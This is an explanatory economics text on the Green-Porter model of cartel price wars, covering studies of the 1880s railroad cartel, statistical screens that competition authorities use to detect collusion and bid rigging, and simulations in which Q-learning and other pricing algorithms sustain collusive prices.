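Green and Porter required four things of an industry. First, it must be stable over time, so that firms know what to expect from one another. Second, firms must compete only through how much they produce. If they could offer different products or divide the market into regions, they could punish a suspected cheat without starting a price war that hurts every firm.

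All information except each firm's own output must be public. The firms need to know one another's costs and watch the same price, or they could disagree about whether a price war had started. Finally, the information they watch must be an imperfect guide to the other firms' actions. This rules out markets with a few publicly announced sales, such as sealed-bid contracts, and markets where firms receive complete and current figures on everyone's market share.

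Green and Porter called the direct applicability of their model "severely limited". Most online marketplaces don't fit it, because sellers choose prices rather than quantities and post them publicly. A similar model could still apply where sellers give hidden discounts. Green and Porter noted that a version in which firms watch their own market shares would be closer to Stigler's theory.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

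Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their conditions quite well. Railroads were expensive to build and fairly cheap to run, so if competition pushed rates down to running costs, their owners could not recover what they had spent on the track. The lines that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, which was legal at the time. Its organiser, Albert Fink, announced the official rate each week and collected detailed records of what each railroad shipped.

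According to Ellison, Fink's records came from people hired to count railroad cars leaving Chicago. Everyone therefore knew the quantities, but a railroad could secretly charge a shipper less than the official rate. This is the reverse of the Green-Porter model, in which firms see the price but not the quantities. The railroads still had to guess whether one of them had cheated. If the Pennsylvania Railroad carried an unusually large amount of grain one week, the cause might have been a secret rate cut or greater demand for shipping grain to Philadelphia.

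*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) tested whether the cartel switched between collusion and price wars. The data cover 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886. The official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds of grain and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents.

A fall in the rate might simply reflect weak demand, so Porter estimated demand and pricing together:

log(quantity) = α₀ − α₁ log(rate) + α₂ (lakes open) + error

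log(rate) = β₀ + β₁ log(quantity) + β₂ (colluding) + error

"Lakes open" is 1 in weeks when ships could use the Great Lakes and 0 when ice blocked them. Ships were cheaper than trains, so the railroads lost business when the lakes were open. To separate the equations, Porter assumed that the ice affected the rate only through demand, and that collusion affected demand only through the rate. The coefficient β₂ measures how much higher the rate was when the railroads colluded, at the same level of traffic.

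Porter first used press reports to identify the weeks of price war, and estimated that collusion raised the rate by about 46%. But Porter did not fully trust the reports, and also estimated the model without them, using a switching regression. This method assumes that each week belongs to one of two pricing regimes, without specifying which. It finds the two pricing equations that make the data most likely, then calculates the probability that each week belongs to each regime. With this method, the estimated effect of collusion was about 72%, and roughly a quarter of the weeks were classified as price wars.

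Porter's test rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in price and quantity. The raw data are also hard to explain with a single regime. The rate was between 30 and 40 cents before the first price war in the record, then dropped to 16 cents from one week to the next. As Ellison remarked, the cost of moving grain to the coast cannot have halved in a week.

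The switching regression explained 86% of the variation in rates, against 32% when Porter used the press reports. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the method uses the rates to identify which weeks were price wars. Porter also had to assume a shape for the distribution of the random errors, and he chose the normal distribution. Ellison explained that without such an assumption, the data could equally come from a single pricing equation whose errors cluster around two values.

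Porter's method also differs from the Green-Porter model in treating the random shocks as unrelated to the switches between collusion and war, whereas in the model a bad shock starts a war. Green and Porter calculated that the method would therefore misdescribe about one observation in 50, the week when the price first falls below the trigger. They thought the bias would probably be small, but in the worst case these weeks would make up about a tenth of those the method counts as war, enough to distort the estimate of wartime prices.

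*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) found better support for Porter's division of the weeks, using an 1893 Senate report that listed the rate all the railroads were supposed to charge. The cartel's rate matched it in 251 weeks, close to the 246 that Porter's estimates had put in the collusive regime. The press reports gave only 203. The Senate figures still come from rates, so they don't show what the railroads were doing in private, but they don't depend on Porter's equations.

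### How closely did the railroads follow the model?

As well as two regimes, the Green-Porter model predicts that price wars last for several weeks in a row and begin after something that looks like cheating. Porter's method tested neither of these predictions about wars, because it treated each week's regime as independent of the previous week's. Ellison (1994) re-examined the cartel to test both.

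Ellison let the probability of colluding next week depend on whether the railroads were colluding this week. The estimates imply that collusion had about a 97% chance of continuing into the next week, while a price war had about a 7% chance of ending. At those rates, collusion would last about 38 weeks on average and a war about 14, so the railroads would be at war 28% of the time. This is close to the pattern in Green and Porter's hypothetical industry, though the railroads' wars are somewhat longer.

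Ellison also allowed for weeks of strong demand tending to follow one another, which raised the estimated elasticity of demand. Porter had estimated it at about 0.8, meaning that a 1% higher rate would reduce traffic by 0.8%. At that elasticity the railroads could have raised their rate, carried less grain and earned more revenue, so a cartel maximising its profit should have charged more. Ellison's estimate was 1.8, which is consistent with a cartel maximising its profit.

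The elasticity also affects how collusive the rates appear. Economists often measure this with a conduct parameter, θ, defined by

(rate − marginal cost)/rate = θ/elasticity

A θ of 0 means that firms charge marginal cost, and 1 means that they charge the monopoly price. If the railroads charged marginal cost during price wars, Porter's estimates give θ = 0.336 for the collusive weeks. That is about what three equal firms would reach under Cournot competition, which is how firms behave during price wars in Green and Porter's model. Ellison's estimates raise θ to about 0.85, close to monopoly pricing. Economists can therefore infer either a weak or a strong cartel from the same weekly data, depending on how they model demand.

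The evidence on what started the wars is less convincing. If the cartel followed something like the Green-Porter model, its members should have been more likely to start a war after a suspicious pattern of shipments. Ellison tested several such patterns, including an unusually large or small share for one railroad and a surprise in total demand. An unusually large share and a surprise in demand both seemed to make a war more likely, but the effects were only marginally significant.

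The threat of a price war was also too weak to deter cheating. Ellison said in the lecture that a railroad that cheated might gain 10% in market share while raising the probability of war by only a few percent, so it would do better to cheat. This conflicts with the model, in which the risk of war is large enough to deter every firm from cheating. Ellison also found signs that demand in some weeks was suspiciously high for the official rate, which suggests that some railroads were giving secret discounts.

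One explanation is that Fink was too slow to start price wars, so the members had a reason to cheat and did. Another is that the real trigger is missing from the data, which record official rates, not necessarily what shippers paid. If a railroad secretly cut its rate and the others secretly responded, the war would appear in the record a week or more late, and an economist would look for its cause in the wrong week. There were also only eight to 11 wars to study. Ellison later regretted not estimating a version of the model that assumes the punishments were strong enough to deter cheating, to see whether it could explain the data.

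It is also unclear whether unexpectedly low or unexpectedly high demand started the price wars. In the Green-Porter model, weak demand starts a war because it lowers the price. Ellison wrote in his slides that unexpectedly low demand led to wars, as the model predicts, but in the lecture he said that high demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh measured traders' expectations using the prices of grain for immediate and future delivery in Chicago and New York. They found that wars followed mistakes in the traders' forecasts of New York prices, and that unusual market shares did not explain the wars. But one of the mistakes they had in mind was an unexpected jump in the price of grain, after which the railroads would wish they had shipped more and charged more. That would be a case of unexpectedly strong demand, which never starts a war in the original model.

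The studies also disagree about whether predictable changes in demand affected the railroads' pricing. Ellison found little sign that they affected rates, while Mariuzzo and Walsh found that the cartel's markups followed them. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, also stressed that the members knew they would lose business when the Great Lakes opened to shipping.

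*The JEC Revisited* instead attributes the cartel's troubles to the railroads' heavy debts, on the theory that firms in debt are less likely to keep to a collusive agreement. It compares the railroads with the express delivery companies of the time, which were creditors and whose own cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. With only two cartels to compare, debt may not be the difference that mattered, but the comparison suggests that colluding in the 1880s did not inevitably lead to price wars.

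Price data alone may not settle such questions. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* instead uses documents from a cartel of bromine producers that operated between 1885 and 1914. The documents show that the producers' success depended on factors that matter in models like Green and Porter's, including what the firms could observe, how they could punish one another and what they expected their rivals to do. An economist with only a series of weekly prices has to infer all of these.

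## Which signs of collusion do price screens look for, and how often are they right?

An authority that screens hundreds of markets cannot study each one as closely as economists have studied the railroad cartel. It usually has little data besides prices, so it looks for simple signs that should be common under collusion and rare under competition.

### High margins and sudden changes

Harrington advises against screening for the most obvious sign of collusion, the high margins that firms form cartels to earn. Firms also earn high margins when they have patents or distinctive products, or when their customers find it hard to compare prices, and Harrington suspects that these cases are far more common than collusion. Colluding firms may also have margins that look unremarkable. An economist who assumed quantity competition would see nothing unusual in the two cable shops' margins at $8. Harrington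 also cites a 1976 study in which colluding industries were less profitable than others. One possible reason is that firms able to keep prices high without an illegal agreement don't need one.

Outsiders rarely have the cost data to measure a margin. The US Federal Trade Commission instead compared petrol prices in different cities and investigated any that were unusually high. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that these high prices tended to disappear quickly or have an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline.

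A sudden rise in the margin is more informative than a high margin, because a change in costs or demand big enough to cause the rise should be easy to find. Economists call a lasting change in how firms set prices a structural break. A cartel should cause one when it forms and another when it collapses. A test for a break is most convincing when evidence other than the prices, such as the founding of a trade association, suggests a likely date.

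Oklahoma's highway department began to receive identical bids for asphalt some time after the refiners formed an association. From 1957 the bids were all 10.25 cents a gallon, while the same suppliers won contracts in other states at an average of 6 cents. Delivery within Oklahoma cost at most 2.48 cents, so a supplier that bid 10.24 cents could have won more contracts and kept at least 7.76 cents a gallon. Competing firms would have undercut each other rather than bid the same price for years.

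An authority that checks for a break every month will sometimes find one by chance. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, two years of monthly checks will produce at least one false alarm 71% of the time. Statisticians have designed tests that correct for repeated checking. Even a real break may have an innocent cause, because prices can also jump when two firms merge or a competitor leaves.

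### Why would a cartel keep its prices calm?

Many screens look for prices that change too little. One reason is that cartel members have to agree on each new price, which takes effort and risks exposure, so they change prices less often than competing firms would.

Harrington describes two other explanations. In a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, each firm's costs vary and only the firm knows them. The cartel would earn the most if the firm with the lowest cost made all the sales, but then every firm would claim to have the lowest cost. The cartel could discourage false claims by requiring firms that report low costs to charge low prices, but the low prices would lose them much of the profit. If the members are patient enough, they earn more by ignoring costs and keeping one fixed price.

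In a model by Harrington and a co-author, buyers become suspicious when prices move in unfamiliar ways, so the cartel passes on only part of any change in costs, and does so slowly. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, do not find the existing theory wholly convincing, and the case for the variance screen rests mostly on evidence from known cartels.

The usual measure is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the price divided by its mean:

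CV = σ/μ

The coefficient of variation (CV) is a price's standard deviation divided by its mean, which makes cheap and expensive products comparable. A price that averages $10 with a standard deviation of 50 cents has a CV of 0.05, and so does one that averages $100 with a standard deviation of $5.

### Frozen perch and Louisville petrol

The best-known evidence for the variance screen comes from the US military's purchases of frozen perch fillets in Philadelphia. Suppliers rigged the bids until 1988, when reports of an investigation ended their conspiracy. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues compared the 18 months before the conspiracy ended with the year after, leaving out a transition of about ten weeks.

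The average price fell by 16% after the collapse, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound. The standard deviation rose by 263%, from about 8 cents to 28 cents, so the CV went from 0.022 to 0.095. The standard deviation of the price of fresh perch, the main cost, rose by only 52%. The change in variability would have been much easier to see than the change in the average price.

The researchers then looked for similarly steady prices at 279 petrol stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky. They used the prices that drivers with company fuel cards paid between 1996 and 2002, and filled in missing days with statistical estimates. A local cartel should have appeared as a cluster of neighbouring stations with high, steady prices.

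They found no suspicious area. The highest CV at any station was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the CV for perch had more than quadrupled. The most expensive stations were mostly on major roads with no close competitor.

The stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed collusion, as Abrantes-Metz and colleagues acknowledge. Because the screen compared stations with one another, it could not have found a citywide cartel. The researchers thought such a cartel would be too difficult to organise.

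### Do other cartels have calm prices?

Bolotova, Connor and Miller (2005), in *The Impact of Collusion on Price Behavior*, studied two international cartels of the 1990s, one in lysine, an animal-feed ingredient, and one in citric acid. They estimated that collusion raised the price of lysine by 25 cents a pound and the price of citric acid by 9 cents. The simple average price of lysine rose less, from about 103 cents before the cartel to 110 cents in its main phase. Price variance was lower during the lysine cartel than before or after it, but higher during the citric acid cartel.

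*Collusion and Price Dispersion* (Connor, 2004) adds two products, whose names are confidential, sold by an alleged US cartel. The table compares the CVs. Those for lysine and citric acid are calculated from the means and variances that Bolotova and colleagues report, and the one for lysine covers the main phase of the lysine cartel.

| Product | Before collusion | During collusion | After collusion |
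|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen perch | – | 0.022 | 0.095 |
| Lysine | 0.158 | 0.077 | 0.093 |
| Citric acid | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| Confidential product A | 0.196 | 0.134 | – |
| Confidential product B | 0.159 | 0.127 | – |

No single threshold would work for all these products, because the price of product A varied more under collusion than the price of perch did under competition. A variance screen therefore has to compare a market with its own past or with a similar market, and an authority may not have either comparison available.

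The lysine result is weaker than it looks. Before the cartel, a new producer entered the market and the price fell from $1.30 to 64 cents. The existing producers admitted that they had fixed prices before the new producer entered. The high CV in the pre-cartel period therefore reflects the end of an earlier cartel more than ordinary competition. The difference between the CV during the cartel and the CV after it is small.

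Citric acid prices rose gradually after the cartel formed, and a screen counts that rise as variation. When the cartel ended, long-term contracts kept prices close to the collusive level for a while, so prices varied least after collusion had formally stopped. In Bolotova and colleagues' statistical models, neither cartel's effect on price variance was significant at the 5% level.

### Calm prices or price wars?

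Green and Porter's model predicts recurring price wars rather than stable prices. Harrington reconciles the two predictions by distinguishing price variation within a single phase, whether collusion or price war, from variation across both kinds of phase. Prices may be stable within each phase, but the full record also includes the jumps between phases.

In the earlier example with two firms, the price has a CV of about 0.04 while the firms collude, and it would have the same CV if they always competed, because demand shocks in that model move the price by the same percentage either way. Over a long record that includes price wars, the CV is about 0.15. A variance screen would miss this cartel with either a short or a long record.

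Stable prices are a reasonable sign of collusion when sellers can see one another's prices or bids, because the cartel then doesn't need price wars. Costs must also vary enough that competitive prices would vary too. Price wars are a better sign when sellers can't observe one another's prices or output and demand fluctuates unpredictably, provided the record is long enough to include several.

An authority should decide which sign to look for before it sees the prices. If it treats both unusually stable and unusually volatile prices as suspicious, it will flag many competitive markets. Stable prices can have innocent causes, such as steady costs or long contracts. In Louisville, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues thought some gas stations' prices might be steadier because an oil company set them centrally.

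### Suspicious bids

When a buyer invites bids, a screen can measure how far apart the bids for a single contract are, instead of how much prices change over time. This avoids the conflict with Green and Porter.

Identical bids are the extreme case. In the 1950s, seven firms each bid exactly $198,438.24 to supply conductor cable to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari (2010), in *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications*, call this a very strong signal of coordination. Identical sealed bids are much stronger evidence than matching prices in two online shops, because the bidders could not see one another's bids. But few cartels are careless enough to submit identical bids. In the 1970s, a US Justice Department unit that looked for them found no conspiracies in six years.

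Bids can also be suspicious when they don't follow costs. In a study of milk contracts for Ohio schools, competing dairies bid more for schools farther from their plants, since delivery cost more. Two of the three dairies suspected of collusion bid less for distant schools. Porter and a co-author argued that this happened because the dairies colluded near their plants and faced competition farther away.

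Switzerland's competition authority built its screen from the habits of road-building cartels it had already caught. In the canton of Ticino, where cartel members met every week, the bids for each contract had an average coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.03. After the cartel collapsed, the average rose to 0.098. Imhof and colleagues also noticed that the losing bids were usually close together, with the winning bid well below them. Witnesses said cartels kept the chosen winner's bid 3–5% below the next one, so that it would win even if the buyer also considered quality. The losing bids stayed close together because no bidder wanted to look overpriced.

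To measure this gap, Imhof and colleagues used the relative distance (RD):

RD = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

Suppose four firms bid 100, 104, 105 and 106 thousand francs. The CV is 0.025. The gap between the two lowest bids is 4 and the standard deviation of the losing bids is 1, so the RD is 4. Imhof and colleagues treated any RD above 1 as suspicious.

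They applied the two measures to 282 road-building contracts that one canton had awarded between 2004 and 2010, without prior information about collusion. Neither measure changed noticeably over the years, but a cartel may include only some firms or contracts, so they flagged the 80 contracts with a CV of at most 0.06 and an RD above 1. A looser cartel in the canton of Aargau had an average CV of 0.06, so the screen would probably have missed many of its contracts.

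Of the 138 firms in the data, 17 had bid on at least a tenth of the flagged contracts. The same 17 appeared when the researchers used stricter thresholds. The researchers then checked which firms often bid together and where, and found a group of six in a region partly cut off by hills. Those six had won 19 of the region's 21 flagged contracts, and the ones that stayed in the market throughout had each won roughly the same number.

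One innocent explanation for the close bids was that most flagged contracts were open only to invited firms, so they had fewer bidders. Across all the contracts, bids were closer when there were fewer of them. This link disappeared when the researchers removed the flagged contracts, but that is weak evidence against the innocent explanation, because they had chosen those contracts partly for their close bids.

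The investigation provided better evidence. The authority opened it in 2013 because of the screen, found proof of collusion when it searched the firms' premises, and sanctioned eight firms in 2016. The litigation seems to have lasted at least another nine years. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *B-6808/2016* (2025), which probably concerns the same case, is a ruling on a construction firm's appeal against a July 2016 sanction. That ruling is now under appeal.

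### Machine-learning versions

In newer screens, an algorithm sets the thresholds. Researchers calculate several measures for tenders they know were rigged or competitive, and the algorithm learns which combinations of values separate the two. A common choice is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the data.

Machine learning can also help when an honest outsider bids against a cartel. If a fifth firm joined the four in the example and bid 125 thousand francs, the CV would rise from 0.025 to 0.09 and the RD would fall from 4 to 0.4, so neither measure would look suspicious. One Swiss method therefore calculates the measures for every group of three or four bids. Five bids form 15 such groups, one of which is the cartel's four bids, with a CV of 0.025. Some bids in a competitive tender will also be close together by chance,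 so the algorithm must learn from known cases how much closeness is unusual.

The algorithm can learn only from detected cartels. If trained only on Swiss road builders, it may not detect collusion in another industry, let alone on a marketplace where sellers post prices all day.

### How many flags are false?

If collusion is rare, even an accurate screen can produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and that a screen flags 80% of them and 5% of the 980 competitive markets. It would flag 16 collusive markets and 49 competitive ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged markets would be collusive. It would also miss four collusive markets.

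If 200 of the 1,000 markets were collusive, the same screen would produce 160 true flags and 40 false ones, so four-fifths of the flagged markets would be collusive. This may help explain the Swiss success, since the authority chose construction partly because it had recently found several cartels there. For the same reason, a machine-learning screen's accuracy on a sample with many rigged tenders is a poor guide to how often its flags would be right elsewhere.

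Requiring a market to fail two screens reduces false positives. If a second screen had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's, about 13 collusive markets and only two or three competitive ones would fail both. The authority would miss seven collusive markets instead of four. If both screens flagged the same competitive markets, for example because those markets had steady costs, the second would do little to reduce false positives.

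The rates of 80% and 5% are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for real screens. To measure how often a screen flags competitive markets, a researcher needs markets that are certainly competitive, and failing to find a cartel does not prove there isn't one. Known cartels may also be unusual, because many come to light through leniency programmes, which spare the first member to confess. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari argue that these programmes tend to catch cartels that are already close to breaking up, so known cartels may be a poor guide to the most durable ones.

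Defenders of screens compare them with medical screening. Doctors accept false positives because giving every patient a full examination for a rare disease would cost too much. The comparison works best when following up a positive result is cheap, but a cartel investigation can take years.

### The record so far

Authorities have found few cartels by searching for them. The OECD's *Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens to Detect Cartels* (2013) cites a study of 49 cartels that the US Justice Department detected between 1963 and 1972. In 70% of the cases, the lead came from a grand jury investigating another case or from a complaint by a competitor, a customer or a government agency. The OECD found that active searches, which include screens, seemed to have a low success rate. It also warned that screens can't distinguish an illegal cartel from tacit collusion. But in rare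 cases screens have supplied evidence for a court, as in Mexico, where the competition authority used price screens to find rigged bids for medicines.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues ended their 2005 paper unsure whether screening was a good use of scarce resources. The Swiss case is better evidence for screening than any study of a known cartel, because the screen was applied before the authorities knew of the cartel. But it is only one case, and a list of successes leaves out the searches that found nothing.

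Parcell and Franken (2024) applied variance screens to beef and cattle prices as the first step in a study of possible collusion among US meat packers. In Switzerland, the competition authority opened an investigation of builders in the canton of Jura in November 2025. By February 2026 it covered 20 firms and potentially more than 150 tenders. *Detecting Bid Rigging*, a report by the consultancy Swiss Economics, describes the authority as one of the first in the world to detect collusion with statistics, but also says that authorities often learn of bid rigging from whistleblowers. An investigation like the one in Jura is therefore evidence for screening only if a screen prompted it.

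### Can firms adapt to a known screen?

Firms that know what a screen looks for may change their behaviour to avoid it. A screen may stop working against well-informed cartels if it relies on patterns they can alter without losing money. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari therefore want a good screen to be expensive to evade, as well as accurate, easy to use and supported by evidence.

Hiding collusion from the school milk test would have cost the dairies money. To make their bids rise with distance, they would have had to accept less profit near their plants or lose contracts farther away. Harrington thinks the start of a cartel is especially hard to hide for a similar reason. The members want to raise a low price, and they lose profit every month they delay.

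Abrantes-Metz and colleagues make the same argument for the variance screen. If coordinating each price change takes significant effort, a cartel that imitates the movement of competitive prices has to repeat that effort again and again. The argument is weaker when software can change prices with almost no effort.

A screen may still catch cartels that don't know about it. Harrington points out that new cartels keep forming, and their members may not have heard how authorities caught firms in other industries. A cartel that does know about the screen may accept some risk of detection in return for higher prices, in which case the screen will catch fewer cartels but still catch some.

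## Do learning algorithms produce the price wars that Green and Porter predicted?

The firms in Green and Porter's model know one another's costs and share a trigger price, while a learning algorithm starts with no information about its market. Economists have run Q-learning sellers against each other for millions of rounds in simulated markets to find out whether such algorithms still produce price wars.

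### How a Q-learning seller learns

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. In the cable market, a situation might be the two shops' prices yesterday, and an action is a price for today. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the seller's total discounted profit if it takes action a in situation s and then keeps choosing the actions with the highest estimates. After each round, the seller updates only the entry for the action it has just taken:

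new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, δ is the discount factor, s′ is the new situation and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate, α, determines how far a single round moves the estimate.

Suppose a shop's entry for charging $9 is 4,000. The shop charges $9 and earns $225, and the highest entry in the next row is 4,200. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 4,000 + 0.15 × (225 + 0.95 × 4,200), or about 4,032. If both shops kept charging $9, the entry would rise toward 225/(1 − 0.95) = 4,500.

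The seller must also try actions that look worse, or it would never find out that an estimate is wrong. Under a common rule, it chooses at random with probability e^(−βt) in round t. If β is 0.000004, the seller still chooses at random half the time after about 173,000 rounds, and 2% of the time after a million.

Q-learning is slow because each round updates only one entry in the learner's table of estimated payoffs, and each entry needs many visits. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best strategy under certain conditions, but two competing sellers have no such guarantee because each one's learning changes what the other can earn.

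### Two experiments by the same team

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning sellers compete on price, with each seeing the other's last price. The average profit gain was about 85%, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is full collusion.

High profits alone would not have shown that the sellers were colluding. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning firms restricted their output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and such firms can't punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to undercut the other for one round. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices.

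The team then hid the sellers' actions from each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, used a Green-Porter market with the same average demand as the two-firm example above:

price = demand − total output

In each round, demand is equally likely to be 290 or 310. A firm can choose any of 15 outputs between 70 and 105, including the competitive output of 100 and the fully collusive output of 75. It sees only the last price. When one firm produces 80 units and the price is $130, the other may have produced 80 with demand at 290 or 100 with demand at 310.

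The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. A session ended when neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The table gives the average profit gain.

| What the firms see | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Only the last price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

With random demand, hiding the outputs lowered the profit gain by only 3.5 points. The true effect may be larger, because the firms that saw only the price had a smaller table to learn, with 555 entries instead of 3,375. That may be why they did better than the other firms when demand was constant. After adjusting for this advantage, Calvano and colleagues estimate that hiding the outputs lowered the profit gain by 8.9 points. This estimate assumes that a smaller table helps as much with random demand as with constant demand.

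Either way, the algorithms did nearly as well as the cartel in the earlier example, although that cartel faced different shocks. It colluded 80% of the time, so its average profit gain was 80%. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) also found that noisy information about rivals' outputs only partly reduced collusion.

### A punishment that fades

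A Green-Porter price war lasts for a fixed number of periods, so the firms have to remember when it began. The algorithms' memory holds only the last price. If they followed a simple trigger rule, their high output during the war would keep the price below the trigger, and the war would never end.

The algorithms learned to vary the punishment with the price, producing more the lower the last price was. After a sharp fall, both firms raised their output a lot. They then cut it gradually as the price recovered, and returned to their usual outputs over several rounds.

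The researchers checked this by forcing one firm to overproduce for one round while holding demand fixed. The other firm raised its output and then gradually reduced it. It responded less strongly when demand was strong, because overproduction then lowered the price to a level that weak demand could also have caused.

Weak demand leads to the same response even when nobody has cheated, as Green and Porter's theory requires. Because demand in this market is weak half the time, the price record would show frequent small dips rather than a year of calm followed by a ten-week war. Low prices would tend to follow low prices, even though demand in one round is unrelated to demand in the next. An investigator looking for the pattern in Green and Porter's paper could easily miss these dips. The smooth response is an average over many sessions, so individual pairs of firms may have reacted more abruptly.

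Larger shocks made the response look more like a trigger price. With five levels of demand between 250 and 350, the firms hardly reacted to changes among high prices and raised their output slightly after low ones. Their profit gain was 72%, compared with 84% when they could see each other's outputs.

### Traders who punish and traders who don't

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found two ways for trading algorithms to earn high profits in a simulated financial market. Two Q-learning traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of each round. They buy when it is underpriced and sell when it is overpriced, but heavy trading moves the price against both, so they earn more if both trade less. Random orders from other traders help hide each algorithm's orders from the other.

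With little noise, the traders' profit gain was about 75%. The researchers then pushed the price away from its usual level. The traders ignored a small push, but three larger pushes of very different sizes all led to about the same burst of aggressive trading, which weakened in the next round and then stopped. This is closer to Green and Porter's trigger price than to the graded response in Calvano and colleagues' market. When the traders could no longer see the last price, their profit gain fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the profits depended on the threat of punishment.

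With a lot of noise, profits were high again, but the traders no longer punished each other. When the researchers forced one trader to trade aggressively for a round, at the other's expense, the other did not react.

Dou and colleagues trace these profits to a shared learning error. Noise makes aggressive trading especially risky. After a large unlucky loss, a trader lowers its estimate of how profitable aggressive trading is, so it stops trading that way and never corrects the estimate. After a lucky gain, it keeps trading aggressively until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both traders end up too cautious. The researchers call this second route "artificial stupidity" and the first "artificial intelligence".

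| Change | Little noise | A lot of noise |
|---|---|---|
| One trader trades aggressively for a round | Both trade aggressively in the next round | The other trader does not react |
| Noise increases | Profit gain falls | Profit gain rises |
| Traders care more about future profit | Profit gain rises | Profit gain hardly changes |

When Dou and colleagues let the traders learn which learning rate to use, the traders tended to settle on high, error-prone rates, which kept profits high for both. They did so even though a trader with a lower rate averages over more rounds, makes smaller errors and can profit at the other's expense.

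### Sellers who never learn that undercutting pays

Sellers of ordinary products can make similar errors. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Hansen, Misra and Pai tested an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB picks the price with the best average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. It doesn't look at its rival's prices, so it can't punish a rival for undercutting it. When the sellers' profit figures contained little random noise, two UCB sellers' price experiments became synchronized, and their prices ended up above the competitive level.

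If the two cable shops always tried the same price on the same day, each would earn $225 at $9 and $125 at $7. Neither would ever see the $450 it could earn by undercutting alone, so $9 would look like the best price.

The economists Abada and Lambin blame high prices among Q-learners on too little exploration. *Learning to Charge More* proves that too little exploration can keep prices high even when each seller's Q-table starts with all zeros. With positive probability, all the sellers happen to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase. They never try undercutting, so they never learn that it is profitable, and they stay at the high price. The same process can lock them in at the competitive price. In a later study, Abada and co-authors found that Q-learners with enough random exploration did not collude.

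Some economists call high prices that depend on such errors "spurious" collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* lists conditions for it, including that the algorithms explore little and that sellers often charge the same price.

### Was the punishment real?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, argue that even the best-known example of punishment is not really punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the pricing market used in the 2020 experiment, then switched off learning and tested the finished strategies.

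The researchers reproduced the original result. When they forced one seller to undercut for a round, its rival nearly always cut its own price, both prices recovered, and in 92% of pairs the undercut lost money. But the rival usually cut its price after a forced price rise as well. In 914 of the pairs, prices returned to the same level from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance, whether or not anyone had cheated.

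Better-planned cheating would also have been profitable despite the threat. A seller that knew its rival's strategy could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by deviating for longer than one round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because neither seller tried the profitable deviations. They repeated the tests on five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, and the possible gain was still 10.4%.

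This criticism may apply less to the Green-Porter experiment, where the average firm produced less after a higher price. If a rival held back its output, the other firms should therefore have held back too instead of punishing it. But the evidence of deterrence again comes from forcing a firm to deviate for a single round, and firms might have gained from deviating for longer.

Sivachandran and Paleja's results suggest that collusion depends on both retaliation and sellers' ignorance of what happens when undercutting goes unpunished. Penalising Q-learning sellers for pricing differently after a rival's undercut only partly reduced collusion. Feeding them invented experiences in which undercutting went unpunished had almost no effect by itself. Prices fell to nearly the competitive level only when the researchers did both.

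### What a search for price wars would find

In a market like Dou and colleagues' low-noise one, an investigator could find bursts of competition that follow unusual prices. In a very noisy market, the investigator would find no such bursts, even though the traders' profits are just as far above the competitive level. A search for price wars would also miss the UCB sellers.

Enough noise can eliminate price wars among learning algorithms without eliminating their profits. This makes collusion harder to detect than the Green-Porter model implies, because in that model noisy demand forces a cartel into price wars that outsiders can see. Without price wars, an investigator would need other evidence, such as costs far below prices.

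Finding a price war would not prove that sellers were punishing cheating, either. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's market, prices could fall and recover after a seller tried to raise its price. The price record would look like punishment for cheating even if nobody had cheated and the threat of punishment deterred very little.

### Could this happen outside a simulation?

Critics object that the algorithms take far too long to train. The sellers in the 2020 price experiment needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, which Calvano and colleagues themselves called an open issue. At Amazon's reported pace of one price change every ten minutes, 500,000 rounds would take nine and a half years. Dou and colleagues' traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. Even at a thousand rounds a second, 50 billion would take 19 months, and few markets stay the same for that long.

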